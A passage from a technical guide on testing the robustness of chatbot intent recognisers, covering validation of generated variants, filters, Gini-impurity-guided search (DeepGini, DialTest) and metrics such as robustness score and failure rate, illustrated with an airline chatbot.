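| At least one judge | 25 (56%) | 8 (53%) |

Even by the most lenient count, nearly half of the variants were invalid. The judges disagreed on 18 of the 45 generic variants, more than twice as many as they all accepted. The informal sample is too small to show that informal synonyms are better, since each variant accounts for almost seven percentage points.

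Guichard and colleagues concluded that the scores were not good enough to approve variants automatically but might be useful for ranking them. The generator produced about 50 candidates per seed, so they had people read only the ten highest-ranked and remove the bad ones. This cuts the reading by four-fifths but still leaves 600 candidates for 60 seeds. Guichard and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly and does not solve the problem of disagreement, since a stricter reader would end up with a different test set.

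Liu and colleagues report much better figures for LAUG. Their annotators checked 1,000 utterances from each of its four methods and answered two true-or-false questions, one about the utterance and one about its label.

| Method | What the annotators checked | Utterance appropriate | Label correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word perturbation | Slot names are the same, though values may differ | 95.2% | 97.0% |
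| Paraphrasing | Meaning is the same | 97.1% | 97.7% |
| Simulated speech recognition | Pronunciation is similar | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Simulated disfluency | Meaning is the same | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The annotators for the two tables answered different questions, which is one reason not to conclude that LAUG's variants are six times as good. For example, "I need to counsel my flight to Cambridge" could pass LAUG's check for speech errors because "counsel" sounds like "cancel", even if a reader could not work out what the speaker wanted.

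The generators also differ in how likely they are to change an utterance's intent. Adding "um" to a sentence leaves every original word in place, whereas Guichard and colleagues' generator often replaces the one word that expresses the intent. LAUG protects slot values and filters its paraphrases. It also works with broad labels. MultiWOZ, the dataset behind these figures, has only five intents, such as "inform" and "request", and rewording a sentence is less likely to change its intent from one of these to another than from CancelFlight to ChangeFlight.

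The wording of the question put to raters can affect the result even when the variants are the same. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) object to studies that ask people how "similar" two texts are, because two sentences that differ by one crucial word still look similar. They instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. The output of two well-known synonym-swapping tools averaged 3.28 and 2.70. One tool had changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike".

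In *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers compared altered language-model prompts with the originals and judged at least 85% of the altered prompts acceptable. The researchers had first tuned the settings of each alteration method to preserve meaning, so this figure applies to methods restricted in that way.

An alternative to measuring similarity is to ask people for the label. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports a survey of 378 adults who judged whether texts were positive or negative. They gave the expected label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals, so they disagreed with about one label in nine even on the originals. A reviewer who rejects 10% of a chatbot's variants might therefore reject 10% of the seeds too, and mixing some seeds into the review would help show whether this is so. Results also differed a lot among the nine tools in the survey.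 For four tools, they were not significantly different from those for the originals, while for two others people did little better than guessing.

The same design works for intents. The reviewer sees the variant without its seed and chooses an intent from the list or "unclear". This tests whether the variant keeps its intent, which is what matters to the recogniser, even if its meaning changes. For example, "I need to cancel my flight to Oxford" has a different meaning from the seed but the same intent. Such cases seem to be common. Huang and colleagues found that 71% of the variants they examined had changed in meaning but only 44% had changed label, so at least 27% had a new meaning and the old label.

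### Why false alarms collect among the failures

Huang and colleagues checked only variants that a classifier had apparently got wrong. They ran four word-level testing techniques against five public classifiers, none of which recognised intents. The classifiers judged sentiment, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two questions are equivalent. Of 8,000 variants, 3,262 (40.8%) produced apparent errors. Three crowd workers labelled each variant in a sample of 500 of these errors, 100 per dataset. By majority vote, 44% were false alarms. Only 15% of the sample both read naturally and kept the seed's meaning.

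(The paper says that only 1,435 of the 8,000 variants triggered real errors. But 1,435 is 44% of 3,262, so this looks like the number of false alarms, which would leave about 1,827 real errors.)

Invalid variants make up a larger share of the apparent failures than of all variants, which helps explain how a false alarm rate of 44% can coexist with LAUG's 95% approval rate. A decent recogniser gets most valid variants right but is less likely to return the expected intent for an invalid one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 variants are invalid, and the recogniser misses the expected intent for 95 of the 950 valid variants and 30 of the 50 invalid ones. Only 5% of the variants are invalid, but 30 of the 125 apparent failures, or 24%, are false alarms.

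Recent tests of large language models have the same problem. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, three researchers read 967 apparent violations and judged 62% genuine. Two later papers on the same tool, *LLMORPH* (2026) and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), give the number of violations as 937. *LLMORPH* reports that the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the metamorphic relation and task.

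The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty transformation. For example, a misspelling tool turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Many other false alarms arose because the program treated equivalent free-text answers as different. Intent recognition largely avoids this problem, since the recogniser chooses from a fixed list. In the same experiments, a task with three possible labels had no false alarms from comparing outputs. Nearly all the checking effort for intents can therefore go into the variants.

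Rerunning a test does not help identify bad variants. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* ran each failing test ten times in total. Of the false alarms caused by faulty transformations, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the genuine failures. This makes sense because rerunning a test can change the model's answer but does not repair a faulty sentence. Keeping only the most repeatable failures could even raise the proportion of false alarms.

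### What automatic filters miss

Reading every variant is slow, so testers use programs to discard the worst ones first. *Fluency filters* use a language model to estimate how natural a sentence is. The one in AEON hides each token in turn and asks BERT, a pretrained language model, how probable the hidden token is. It then combines the results:

naturalness = 0.6 × lowest probability + 0.4 × average probability

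Giving so much weight to the lowest probability means a single odd word can pull down a sentence's score, which helps filter out variants like "I need require to cancel my flight". But a fluent sentence can still have the wrong intent. When a testing tool changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" to "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece" in a film review, the result scored 0.22 and passed AEON's threshold of 0.21. "I need to book my flight to Cambridge" would probably also pass any fluency filter.

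Fluency filters also wrongly reject variants with deliberate noise. "I need to csncel my flight" contains a very improbable token, but a tester studying typing errors wants to keep it. Fluency filters are only appropriate for variants that are supposed to be clean.

*Embedding filters* convert the seed and the variant into vectors and measure their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. These filters have trouble with the edits that testers make. If two sentences share all but one word, the shared words dominate the score. The differing words may also have similar vectors, because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts. Huang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.846 between BERT's vectors for "reject" and "accept", and 0.978 between "Tom" and "Jack". In an airline's system, a filter could miss a change from "book" to "cancel".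 Models trained specifically to compare sentences can make this mistake too, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a lack of training pairs with few but vital differences.

AEON tries to fix this by giving extra weight to the place where the texts differ. It finds the changed tokens, takes a short patch around each (the token and two neighbours on either side), and compares the patches as well as the whole texts:

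similarity = 0.1 × lowest patch similarity + 0.2 × average patch similarity + 0.7 × whole-text similarity

In an invented example, the seed and "I need to book my flight to Cambridge" have a whole-text similarity of 0.95, but the patches around "cancel" and "book" have a similarity of 0.60. The combined score is 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.665 = 0.845. A filter with a threshold of 0.87 would accept the variant on whole-text similarity alone but reject it on the combined score. The neighbouring words also help detect synonyms that have the wrong sense in context, such as "indicted", which can replace "charged" in a courtroom but not in "100% charged".

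The similarity threshold depends on the task. Huang and colleagues used 0.87 for sentiment and 0.91 for question equivalence, so a chatbot developer would have to find a new value from human judgements. If a relation requires the intent to change, the developer has to reverse the filter and discard variants that are too similar to the seed.

With both filters in place, the false alarm rate fell from 44% to 26.2%, but about one in four apparent failures was still a false alarm.

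Raising the thresholds further removes more bad variants but also leaves fewer that fool the classifier. Morris and colleagues adjusted TextFooler, a synonym-swapping tool, until judges agreed on average that its changes preserved meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum between sentences to 0.98, and used a grammar checker to reject variants with new errors. On film reviews, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18, but the share of seeds for which the tool could fool the classifier dropped from 86.6% to 10.6%.

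Many of the earlier successes were surely false alarms, but the success rate also fell because the stricter tool had far fewer words to choose from. A rule that admits only the closest neighbours of "cancel" could exclude "scrap", which is a good test. When Morris and colleagues removed only the word-similarity rule, the success rate went back up to 52.9%. Removing only the grammar checker raised it to just 11.6%, so the checker had little effect on how often the tool succeeded.

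A *paraphrase detector*, such as the one that Le and colleagues combined with their generator, can learn from suitable training pairs that "book" and "cancel" are not interchangeable. However, it may have the same gaps in vocabulary as the recogniser. If "axe my flight" is new to both, the detector may reject the variant that would have exposed the gap. A detector can also be too strict, since "cancel my flight" is not a full paraphrase of the seed but has the same intent. A high rejection rate therefore does not show that most of the rejected variants were invalid.

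The newest option is to use a *large language model* as the judge. In an early test, *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) compared human and model ratings of fluency and preserved meaning for news titles altered with synonyms. The researchers chose these texts partly because a model may have seen little like them in training. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that people and GPT-4 both rated its variants well above those of older tools. This agreement about which tool is better is encouraging, but a tester needs the judge to be right about individual sentences, which is harder.

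Current models understand text far better than those of 2023 and should have no difficulty with "I need to offset my flight". This skill may be a disadvantage with garbled text, because a model might decipher a sentence that would baffle a human agent. The 2025 metamorphic study reports that the models it tested sometimes handled heavily altered inputs suspiciously well, though it tentatively attributes this to the models having seen the original data in training.

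A model judge should also be a different model from the recogniser. Otherwise, both may misread the same valid variant, and the tester will discard a real failure. A single verdict does not show how much people would disagree, so if the judge accepts "nix", the tester still does not know how many of the airline's customers would accept it.

### Correcting the failure rate

After people review the variants, the tester has to recalculate the failure rate without the invalid ones. Suppose a generator makes 200 variants and the recogniser gives an unexpected intent for 60 of them, an apparent failure rate of 30%. Reviewers read all 200 and find 40 invalid variants, including 24 of the 60 apparent failures. That leaves 36 failures among 160 valid variants, a rate of 22.5%.

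| | Unexpected intent | Expected intent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid variants | 36 | 124 | 160 |
| Invalid variants | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The invalid variants have to come out of both the numerator and the denominator:

failure rate = (60 − 24) / (200 − 40) = 36 / 160 = 22.5%

If the recogniser got all the seeds right, its robustness score is therefore 77.5% and not 70%.

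Reviewing only the apparent failures is enough to find faults but not to estimate a failure rate. The tester would know that 36 failures were genuine, but not that 16 of the 140 apparent successes were invalid. Dividing 36 by 200 gives 18%, and removing only the 24 known invalid variants gives 36/176, or 20.5%. Both are too low. The tester can correct this by also reviewing a sample of the apparent successes. If 4 of 35 sampled successes are invalid, the estimate for all 140 is 16.

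The correction can also raise the failure rate. If only 6 of the 40 invalid variants had been among the apparent failures, the rate would have been 54/160, or 33.75%. This could happen with a recogniser that returns CancelFlight for almost any broken sentence about a flight, because most of the invalid variants would then have been counted as successes.

Disputed variants need separate treatment. Suppose the reviewers were divided on 20 of the 160 variants counted as valid, and 12 of these 20 were failures. Excluding the disputed variants lowers the failure rate from 22.5% (36/160) to 17.1% (24/140). The tester can report both rates and list the disputed words so that the developer can look for them in real customer messages. If customers write "nix my flight", the chatbot needs to recognize the intent, even if half the reviewers would never use the word.

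## Choosing which utterances to alter and which variants to run

If a recogniser gets 19 out of 20 valid variants right, a tester who generates them at random has to run about 20 to find each failure. Many of the failures will also have the same cause. If the tester alters ten seed utterances to use the verb "scrap", all ten variants may fail because the recogniser can't handle that word.

Random generation wastes even more runs when the recogniser fails only after several edits. Suppose three words in "I need to cancel my flight to Cambridge" have ten synonyms each. That gives 30 variants with one word replaced, 300 with two and 1,000 with three, for a total of 1,330. A tester could instead run the 30 single replacements, keep the most promising one, and then replace a second word and a third in the same way. These steps take 30, 20 and 10 runs, or 60 in total. This is *guided generation*,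 and it is hard to decide which variant is most promising when the recogniser still gives the right answer.

A small classifier on the tester's own computer can process 1,330 utterances quickly, so the tester may as well run them all. Guidance matters more when each run requires synthesising and transcribing speech, paying for a call to a large language model, or taking a complete chatbot through a conversation. It also matters when nobody knows the correct intent in advance and people have to label each utterance.

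### Gini impurity

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, started from the labelling problem. They had large sets of unlabelled tests for neural networks and wanted people to label first the ones that a network had most likely got wrong. They reasoned that a network is more likely to be wrong when it gives similar probabilities to several classes, and they measured this with *Gini impurity*:

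Gini impurity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities of the N intents. Feng and colleagues explain the formula with bags of shapes, where Gini impurity is the chance that two random draws differ (with the first shape put back before the second draw). If half the shapes are triangles and half are circles, the draws match half of the time, so the impurity is 0.50. If 90% are circles and 10% are triangles, they match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so the impurity is 0.18.

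The same calculation works for an airline chatbot with the intents CancelFlight, BookFlight and ChangeFlight. In these invented examples, the correct intent is always CancelFlight:

| CancelFlight | BookFlight | ChangeFlight | Gini impurity | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.185 | Correct and fairly certain |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.655 | Correct but undecided |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.059 | Wrong and very certain |

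For the first row, the squares are 0.81, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.815 and leave 0.185.

Impurity is highest when all the probabilities are equal, and its maximum is 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of intents. With three intents the maximum is 0.667, so an impurity of 0.655 is close to the maximum. With 50 intents the maximum is 0.98, so a threshold that suits one chatbot may be useless for another with a different number of intents.

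A high impurity also doesn't always mean that the answer is about to change. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 have an impurity of 0.519, while 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 have 0.625. The first set is much closer to a different answer, but Gini impurity ranks it lower. A tester who wants the smallest edit that causes a failure could use the gap between the two highest probabilities instead. According to Feng and colleagues, entropy, another common measure of uncertainty, is almost equivalent to Gini impurity. They chose Gini impurity partly because it needs no logarithms.

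### A guided search, step by step

*DialTest* applied Gini impurity to a different job. Feng and colleagues used it to put existing tests in order, whereas DialTest's developers used it to steer the generation of new ones. A simple search of this kind has six steps:

1. Choose a seed that the recogniser gets right and calculate its impurity.
2. Apply several transformations to produce candidates.
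3. Discard candidates that no longer express the intent.
4. Run the recogniser on the rest and record the intent and all the probabilities.
5. Save every candidate that gets the wrong intent as a failure.
6. Among the others, keep the one with the highest impurity, provided it is higher than before, and go back to step 2 with it. Stop after a set number of rounds or when no candidate raises the impurity.

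The table follows an invented search with two candidates in each of the first two rounds and one in the third:

| Round | Utterance | CancelFlight | BookFlight | ChangeFlight | Gini impurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | I need to cancel my flight to Cambridge | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.185 |
| 1 | I need to cancel my trip to Cambridge | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.265 |
| 1 | I need to drop my flight to Cambridge | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.555 |
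| 2 | I need to drop my trip to Cambridge | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.585 |
| 2 | I have to drop my flight to Cambridge | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.655 |
| 3 | I have to drop my Cambridge flight | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.620 |

The search keeps "drop my flight" after the first round and "have to drop" after the second. Neither causes a failure, but each brings the chatbot closer to one. In the third round, the chatbot's answer changes to BookFlight.

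The impurity falls in that round, from 0.655 to 0.620, because the chatbot is starting to settle on the wrong intent. A program that kept only candidates with rising impurity would discard this failure, so it has to compare the predicted intent with the seed's label before checking impurity.

When the seed has a label, one minus the probability of the expected intent is a simpler guide. In the table, this rises from 0.10 for the seed to 0.40, 0.60 and finally 0.70 along the search path, and it keeps rising after the answer has changed. Gini impurity is better for unlabelled utterances, where the tester doesn't know which probability to watch.

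Checking validity matters more in a guided search because edits accumulate. If each edit has a 5% chance of destroying the intent, about 14% of the utterances will be invalid after three edits (1 − 0.95³). The guide can increase this share by favoring invalid utterances. For example, "I need to my flight to Cambridge" would probably leave the chatbot undecided, and rightly so, but a search without a validity filter would select the sentence for its high impurity and edit it further.

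A search that keeps only the best candidate can also miss failures that need two edits together, such as "scrap" with "could you", because either edit alone may raise the impurity only a little. Keeping the best five candidates in each round instead of one makes such misses less likely, but takes up to five times as many runs.

### Confident errors

An utterance with probabilities of 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01 produces the worst kind of error for the passenger, because the chatbot classifies a request to cancel as a request to book with near certainty. Yet the utterance's impurity of 0.059 is lower than that of the correctly recognised seed.

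How much this matters depends on whether the tester knows the correct intent. If the program runs a variant of a labelled seed and gets the wrong intent, the error shows up at once, whatever the impurity. But the program may never produce that variant if doing so requires altering candidates with low impurity. The problem is more serious for unlabelled requests from a live system. If people label only the 500 most uncertain requests out of 10,000, a confident error is likely to be among the 9,500 that nobody reads.

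Such errors would be rare if the recogniser were well calibrated, meaning that about 97% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.97 are correct. *Self healing through error detection attribution and retraining* points out that neural models are often poorly calibrated, and criticises an earlier system for relying on low confidence scores to find misunderstood utterances. Its method combines confidence scores with features of the interaction. For instance, if a user immediately rephrased a request, that would suggest a misunderstanding even if the recogniser had been certain.

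For generated variants, the easiest remedy is to reserve some runs for candidates chosen at random. A tester with 1,000 runs might use 800 for the guided search and 200 for random variants. Random selection will find fewer failures, but it won't exclude variants for having low impurity.

### The evidence from DeepGini and DialTest

Feng and colleagues tested Gini impurity only on image classifiers. They used four datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing and small colour photographs) with two networks for each, and added images that four attack methods had altered to fool the networks.

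They compared it with *neuron coverage*, which adapts an idea from ordinary software testing. Testers try to execute as many lines of code as possible, since tests can't reveal a fault in a line that never runs. One version for neural networks counts a neuron as covered when its output exceeds a threshold, and gives priority to tests that cover more neurons.

To score an ordering, Feng and colleagues used the average percentage of fault detection (APFD). For *n* tests, of which the network misclassifies *k*, it is

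APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the misclassified tests) / (k × n) + 1 / (2n)

Suppose a tester has ten utterances, two of which the recogniser gets wrong. APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85 if the errors are in positions 1 and 3, and 0.35 if they are in positions 5 and 9. A random order averages 0.50. Feng and colleagues rescaled the APFD results so that the best possible order scores 1 and the worst 0.

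On handwritten digits with a network called LeNet-5, they obtained these rescaled scores:

| Ordering | Original images | Original and altered images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gini impurity | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Best result from a coverage measure | 0.658 | 0.503 |

Some of the coverage orderings were worse than a random one. Coverage reaches its maximum too quickly to be useful for ordering tests. With one threshold, 22 of the 10,000 original images reached maximum coverage, which left almost no basis for ordering the other 9,978. Gini impurity was also far faster, taking 0.45 seconds to order the original images, while one of the coverage measures took more than nine hours.

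These results are strong, but they may not carry over to intents. A badly written 4 can look like a 9, and the network's probabilities may reflect the resemblance. If a recogniser's training data didn't include "nix", the word creates no such ambiguity. The recogniser may ignore it, rely on "my flight to Cambridge" and return BookFlight with high probability. Recognisers built on pretrained language models cover many more words, but the digits experiment can't show how well their probabilities identify the remaining errors.

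DialTest provides more direct evidence because it was tested on intents and slots. *DialTest* reports "hundreds" of errors, which shows that the search finds faults in such systems but gives little evidence of how well Gini impurity guides it. The error count is also hard to interpret without the number of variants run, since 300 errors would be a rate of 30% in 1,000 variants but only 0.3% in 100,000. Measuring the contribution of Gini impurity would require a comparison with random generation that used the same transformations and the same number of runs.

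The industrial case study has the same limitation. DialTest's developers conclude that it can detect errors and improve robustness in real use. This makes it more credible that the method works outside public datasets, but doesn't establish that an unguided search would have missed those errors.

### Giving productive seeds more mutations

Gini impurity helps a tester choose among the variants of one seed, but the tester also has to decide how many variants to give each seed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *DialTest‐EA* that DialTest treats all seeds equally, although some lead to failures much more readily than others. In *EcoDialTest*, an overlapping group (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed an adaptive mutation schedule for dialogue systems.

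DialTest-EA uses feedback from earlier tests to adjust each seed's *energy*, a software-testing term for how much a seed is mutated. It does this with ant colony optimisation, a search method modelled on how ants find food. Ants leave a scent on the paths they use, and a stronger scent attracts more ants. The scent evaporates, so ants gradually stop using a path that is no longer useful. In DialTest-EA, a seed that produces promising variants gets more mutations in later rounds.

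Suppose three seeds have failure rates of 2%, 10% and 18%, and the tester can run 300 variants. Running 100 variants of each seed would produce 2 + 10 + 18 = 30 failures. Allocating the runs in proportion to the failure rates would give the seeds 20, 100 and 180 variants and produce about 43 failures. The real gain would be smaller because the program has to learn the rates as it goes.

*DialTest‐EA* generated utterances that were harder for the recogniser than those from the original DialTest or random mutation, for both intents and slots. Compared with DialTest, its test cases reduced intent accuracy by more than 14% and slot accuracy by more than 8%.

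The 14% drop could be in percentage points or relative. If the recogniser had scored 70% on DialTest's test cases, a drop of 14 percentage points would leave 56%, while a relative drop of 14% would leave 60.2%. Either difference is substantial if the harder test cases are also valid. Because the search is designed to find difficult utterances, accuracy on them doesn't estimate how often the recogniser will misunderstand users.

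Concentrating on productive seeds can reveal the same fault repeatedly while missing others. In the invented example, about 32 of the 43 failures come from the third seed, and they may all have the same cause. The first seed gets only 20 variants, so a rare but different fault in it could easily go unnoticed. A minimum number of variants per seed and per intent limits this risk.

### Covering the internal states of a recurrent network

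A guide can also aim for different behaviour inside the recogniser instead of uncertain output. *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that does this for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks that update an internal memory after each step of the input. Gates control how much new information enters the memory and how much old information stays.

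The fuller account by Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, defines three kinds of coverage:

| Coverage | What a test has to achieve |
| --- | --- |
| Boundary | Push a gate or memory value close to its highest or lowest level |
| Step-wise | Change the short-term memory sharply at a particular step |
| Temporal | Produce a particular pattern of memory values over several steps |

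In a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the words "like", "horrible" and "fun" caused larger memory changes than "movie", "really" and "had". Tests therefore need influential words at many positions to achieve high step-wise coverage. For temporal coverage, the program divides a stretch of the text into five segments and labels the average memory value in each as one of three levels, a, b or c. This gives 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns, such as "acbab". The coverage rate is the share of targets, such as these patterns, that at least one test has reached.

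The program begins with random edits. Once these stop raising coverage, it finds the test closest to an unmet target, mutates it repeatedly and keeps the mutants that come closest. For text it uses the four random operations from Easy Data Augmentation, as LAUG does. It doesn't combine halves of two texts, although searches of this type usually do, because the result might make no sense.

The aim is to find varied defects, not just as many as possible. Huang, Sun and colleagues say that a coverage measure need not correlate strongly with any one type of error, so high coverage does not prove that the tests are good at finding misunderstood requests. But they found it hard to reach high coverage when all the seeds came from one category, even with thousands of tests, which is a reason to take seeds from every intent.

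The neuron coverage that performed badly in the DeepGini experiments ignores the order of steps, so those results don't show whether the LSTM measures work. Huang, Sun and colleagues tested the LSTM measures on digits, film reviews, molecules and videos, but not on dialogue. For reviews, they limited edits to about 5% of the words and assumed that the meaning survived. A 500-word review will often keep its positive or negative sentiment after 25 words are changed. But 5% of the eight-word Cambridge request is less than one word, and even a single edit could change the intent if the word involved is "cancel". Many current recognisers also have no LSTM, so the tester would need different measures for them.

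### Finding the words that matter

A program can use *token importance* to choose which words to edit first. One way to calculate it is from the network's gradients, which show how much the output would change if the vector for a word changed slightly. If a small change to the vector for "cancel" would greatly reduce the probability of CancelFlight, "cancel" is important and the program edits it first. Le and colleagues tried using these scores to guide the generation of variants for a real intent recogniser.

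A tester who can't calculate gradients can delete one word at a time and measure how the probability changes. This takes eight runs for the Cambridge seed. In an invented example, deleting "cancel" lowers the probability of CancelFlight from 0.90 to 0.30, deleting "flight" lowers it to 0.78, and deleting any other word makes little difference. This method uses the shortened sentences only to measure each word's effect, not as test cases.

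The most important word for the recogniser often carries the intent for people too, so editing it is the quickest way to get either a good test or an invalid one. The importance scores can also expose a fault directly, for instance if "Cambridge" scores higher than "cancel".

### Variety among the tests

A guide that works well may keep leading testers to the same weakness, so they also need some measure of variety. Huang, Sun and colleagues measure variety among variants of a single seed by comparing the directions in which the variants differ from it. If the seed and variants are vectors, the program subtracts the seed from each variant, averages the cosine similarities of all pairs of differences (including each with itself), and reverses the sign of the average.

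If two variants differ from the seed in the same direction, all four similarities are 1 and the diversity is −1. If the directions are at right angles, the similarities are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the diversity is −0.5. If they are opposite, the similarities are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the diversity is 0, the highest possible value. For utterances, the vectors could come from a sentence-embedding model. "I need to scrap my flight" and "I need to axe my flight" would probably differ from the seed in similar directions, and "Cambridge flight, cancel pls" in another.

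Variety alone is a poor goal. Huang, Sun and colleagues warn that it is easy to produce artificially, and they accept it only when the variants also sound natural. A random string of words, for example, would add variety because it differs from the seed in a direction that no sensible variant shares.

### What access each guide needs

With *black-box* access, a tester can only send utterances to the recogniser and read its output, which may be a single intent or a probability for every intent. With *white-box* access, the tester can also read the network's internal values and calculate gradients. Developers usually have white-box access to a model they trained themselves, while a commercial service may return little more than a label.

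| Guide | Access needed | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of the utterances | None, only their text | Ignores how the recogniser responds |
| Past failures of each seed | Labels | Can't rank seeds until some have failed |
| Deleting one word at a time | Probability of the expected intent | One run for every word |
| Probability of the expected intent | That probability and the seed's label | Unusable on unlabelled requests |
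| Gini impurity | Probabilities of all intents | Low for confident errors |
| Token importance from gradients | Internals | Often selects the word that carries the intent |
| LSTM state coverage | Internals of an LSTM | No direct link to wrong intents |

Some services return only the top intent and its probability, which is often enough for a rough estimate of Gini impurity. If the top probability is 0.60 and there are two other intents, the impurity is between 0.48 (one of them has the remaining 0.40) and 0.56 (each has 0.20). If a service returns only the label, the tester can still count how many variants of each seed have failed and give more runs to the seeds with the most failures.

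A tester can run a small trial to find out which guide suits a particular recogniser, since no table can settle this. The tester runs a guided search and a random one with the same seeds, transformations and number of runs, has people check the apparent failures from both, and groups the valid ones by cause. Suppose that after 500 runs each, the guided search has 80 apparent failures, of which 48 are valid, and the random search has 30, of which 24 are valid. The guided search has found twice as many valid failures. But if its 48 come from six unfamiliar words or phrases, and the random search's 24 come from nine, the random search has found more distinct problems for the developer to fix.

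## Robustness tests compared with accuracy, precision, recall and F1

A robustness test differs from an ordinary test of the same recogniser mainly in that the tester scores variants instead of the utterances in a held-out test set. Precision, recall and F1 require only the correct intent and the assigned intent for each utterance, so a tester can calculate them on variants too, as Guichard and colleagues did with AirlineBot.

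Variants also come with seeds, so the tester can measure how much difference the rewording made.

### Robustness score, failure rate and drop

In a hypothetical test, 100 seeds have one valid variant each. The recogniser gets 90 of the seeds right. It also gets the variant right for 72 of those 90 seeds, but for only 2 of the other 10.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
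| Seed right | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Seed wrong | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Guichard and colleagues define the robustness score for an intent as |C| / |T|, where T is the set of variants whose seeds the recogniser got right, and C is the set of variants in T that it also gets right. The same formula works for all intents together:

robustness score = 72 / 90 = 0.80

The other measures use all 100 variants:

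accuracy on variants = 74 / 100 = 0.74

failure rate = 26 / 100 = 0.26

drop = accuracy on seeds − accuracy on variants = 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points

The failure rate is one minus the accuracy on variants. It would also be one minus the robustness score if the recogniser had got every seed right. The accuracy on variants depends on both the seeds and the rewording:

accuracy on variants = (share of seeds right × robustness score) + (share of seeds wrong × share of their variants right) = (0.90 × 0.80) + (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.74

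The robustness score leaves out the 10 seeds that the recogniser got wrong because, if it already misunderstands "I need to cancel my flight", an error on a variant of that sentence can't be attributed to the new wording. But leaving them out inflates the robustness scores of weak recognisers. A second recogniser might get only 50 of the seeds right, along with 45 of those seeds' variants and 5 of the others. Its robustness score is 0.90 and its drop is zero, both better than the first recogniser's results, even though it misunderstands half of the seeds and half of the variants.

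A tester should therefore report accuracy on the seeds next to the robustness score. To compare two recognisers, the tester can use only the seeds that both got right, or compare their accuracy on the same variants.

The drop is also a net figure, so it doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. In the first example, 18 answers changed from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If 30 had changed from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, the drop would still be 16 points, but the recogniser would be much more erratic. McNemar's test uses these two counts to check whether a difference could be due to chance. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) uses it to compare two recognisers on the same utterances, and it works equally well for comparing seeds with variants. If rewording had no overall effect, each of the 20 changed answers would be equally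 likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 would occur about four times in 10,000.

That calculation assumes one variant per seed. When seeds have several variants, the results are no longer independent, and seeds with many variants dominate the total. If one seed has nine variants that all fail and another has a single variant that passes, the pooled robustness score is 0.10, but the average of the two seeds' scores is 0.50. The pooled score summarizes the variants reasonably well, but the average is better if each seed is meant to represent one kind of request.

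### What the two tests found in AirlineBot

Guichard and colleagues ran both approaches on the same chatbot, AirlineBot, which makes it useful for comparing them. People in an online survey typed queries as if to an airline's chatbot, producing 357 utterances for six intents. The researchers removed utterances with faulty syntax, then randomly drew ten per intent for training and another ten for a held-out test set of 60. They also made two sets of variants from the training utterances, one with generic synonyms and one with informal ones.

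| Intent | Recall, held-out | Recall, generic variants | Recall, informal variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BookFlight | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CancelFlight | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| ChangeFlight | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| CheckTime | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| CheckWeather | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FindFlight | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For CancelFlight, the held-out set revealed little of the trouble with unfamiliar verbs. AirlineBot recognised every FindFlight variant, even though it missed three of the ten held-out requests to find a flight.

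How the variants were made probably explains this. Each one differs from a training utterance by a single word or phrasal verb, so the rest of the sentence was already in the recogniser's training data. The people whose utterances make up the held-out set could ask for a flight however they liked. Swapping synonyms one at a time tests vocabulary well, but it doesn't test how the recogniser handles different sentence structures.

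The mean recall over the six intents is 0.85 on the held-out set, 0.87 on the generic variants and 0.88 on the informal ones. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that the variants were slightly easier and would not know that three-quarters of the informal cancellations had failed.

Precision on the variants shows where the failed requests went:

| Intent | Precision, held-out | Precision, generic variants | Precision, informal variants |
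| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BookFlight | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| CancelFlight | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChangeFlight | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| CheckTime | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
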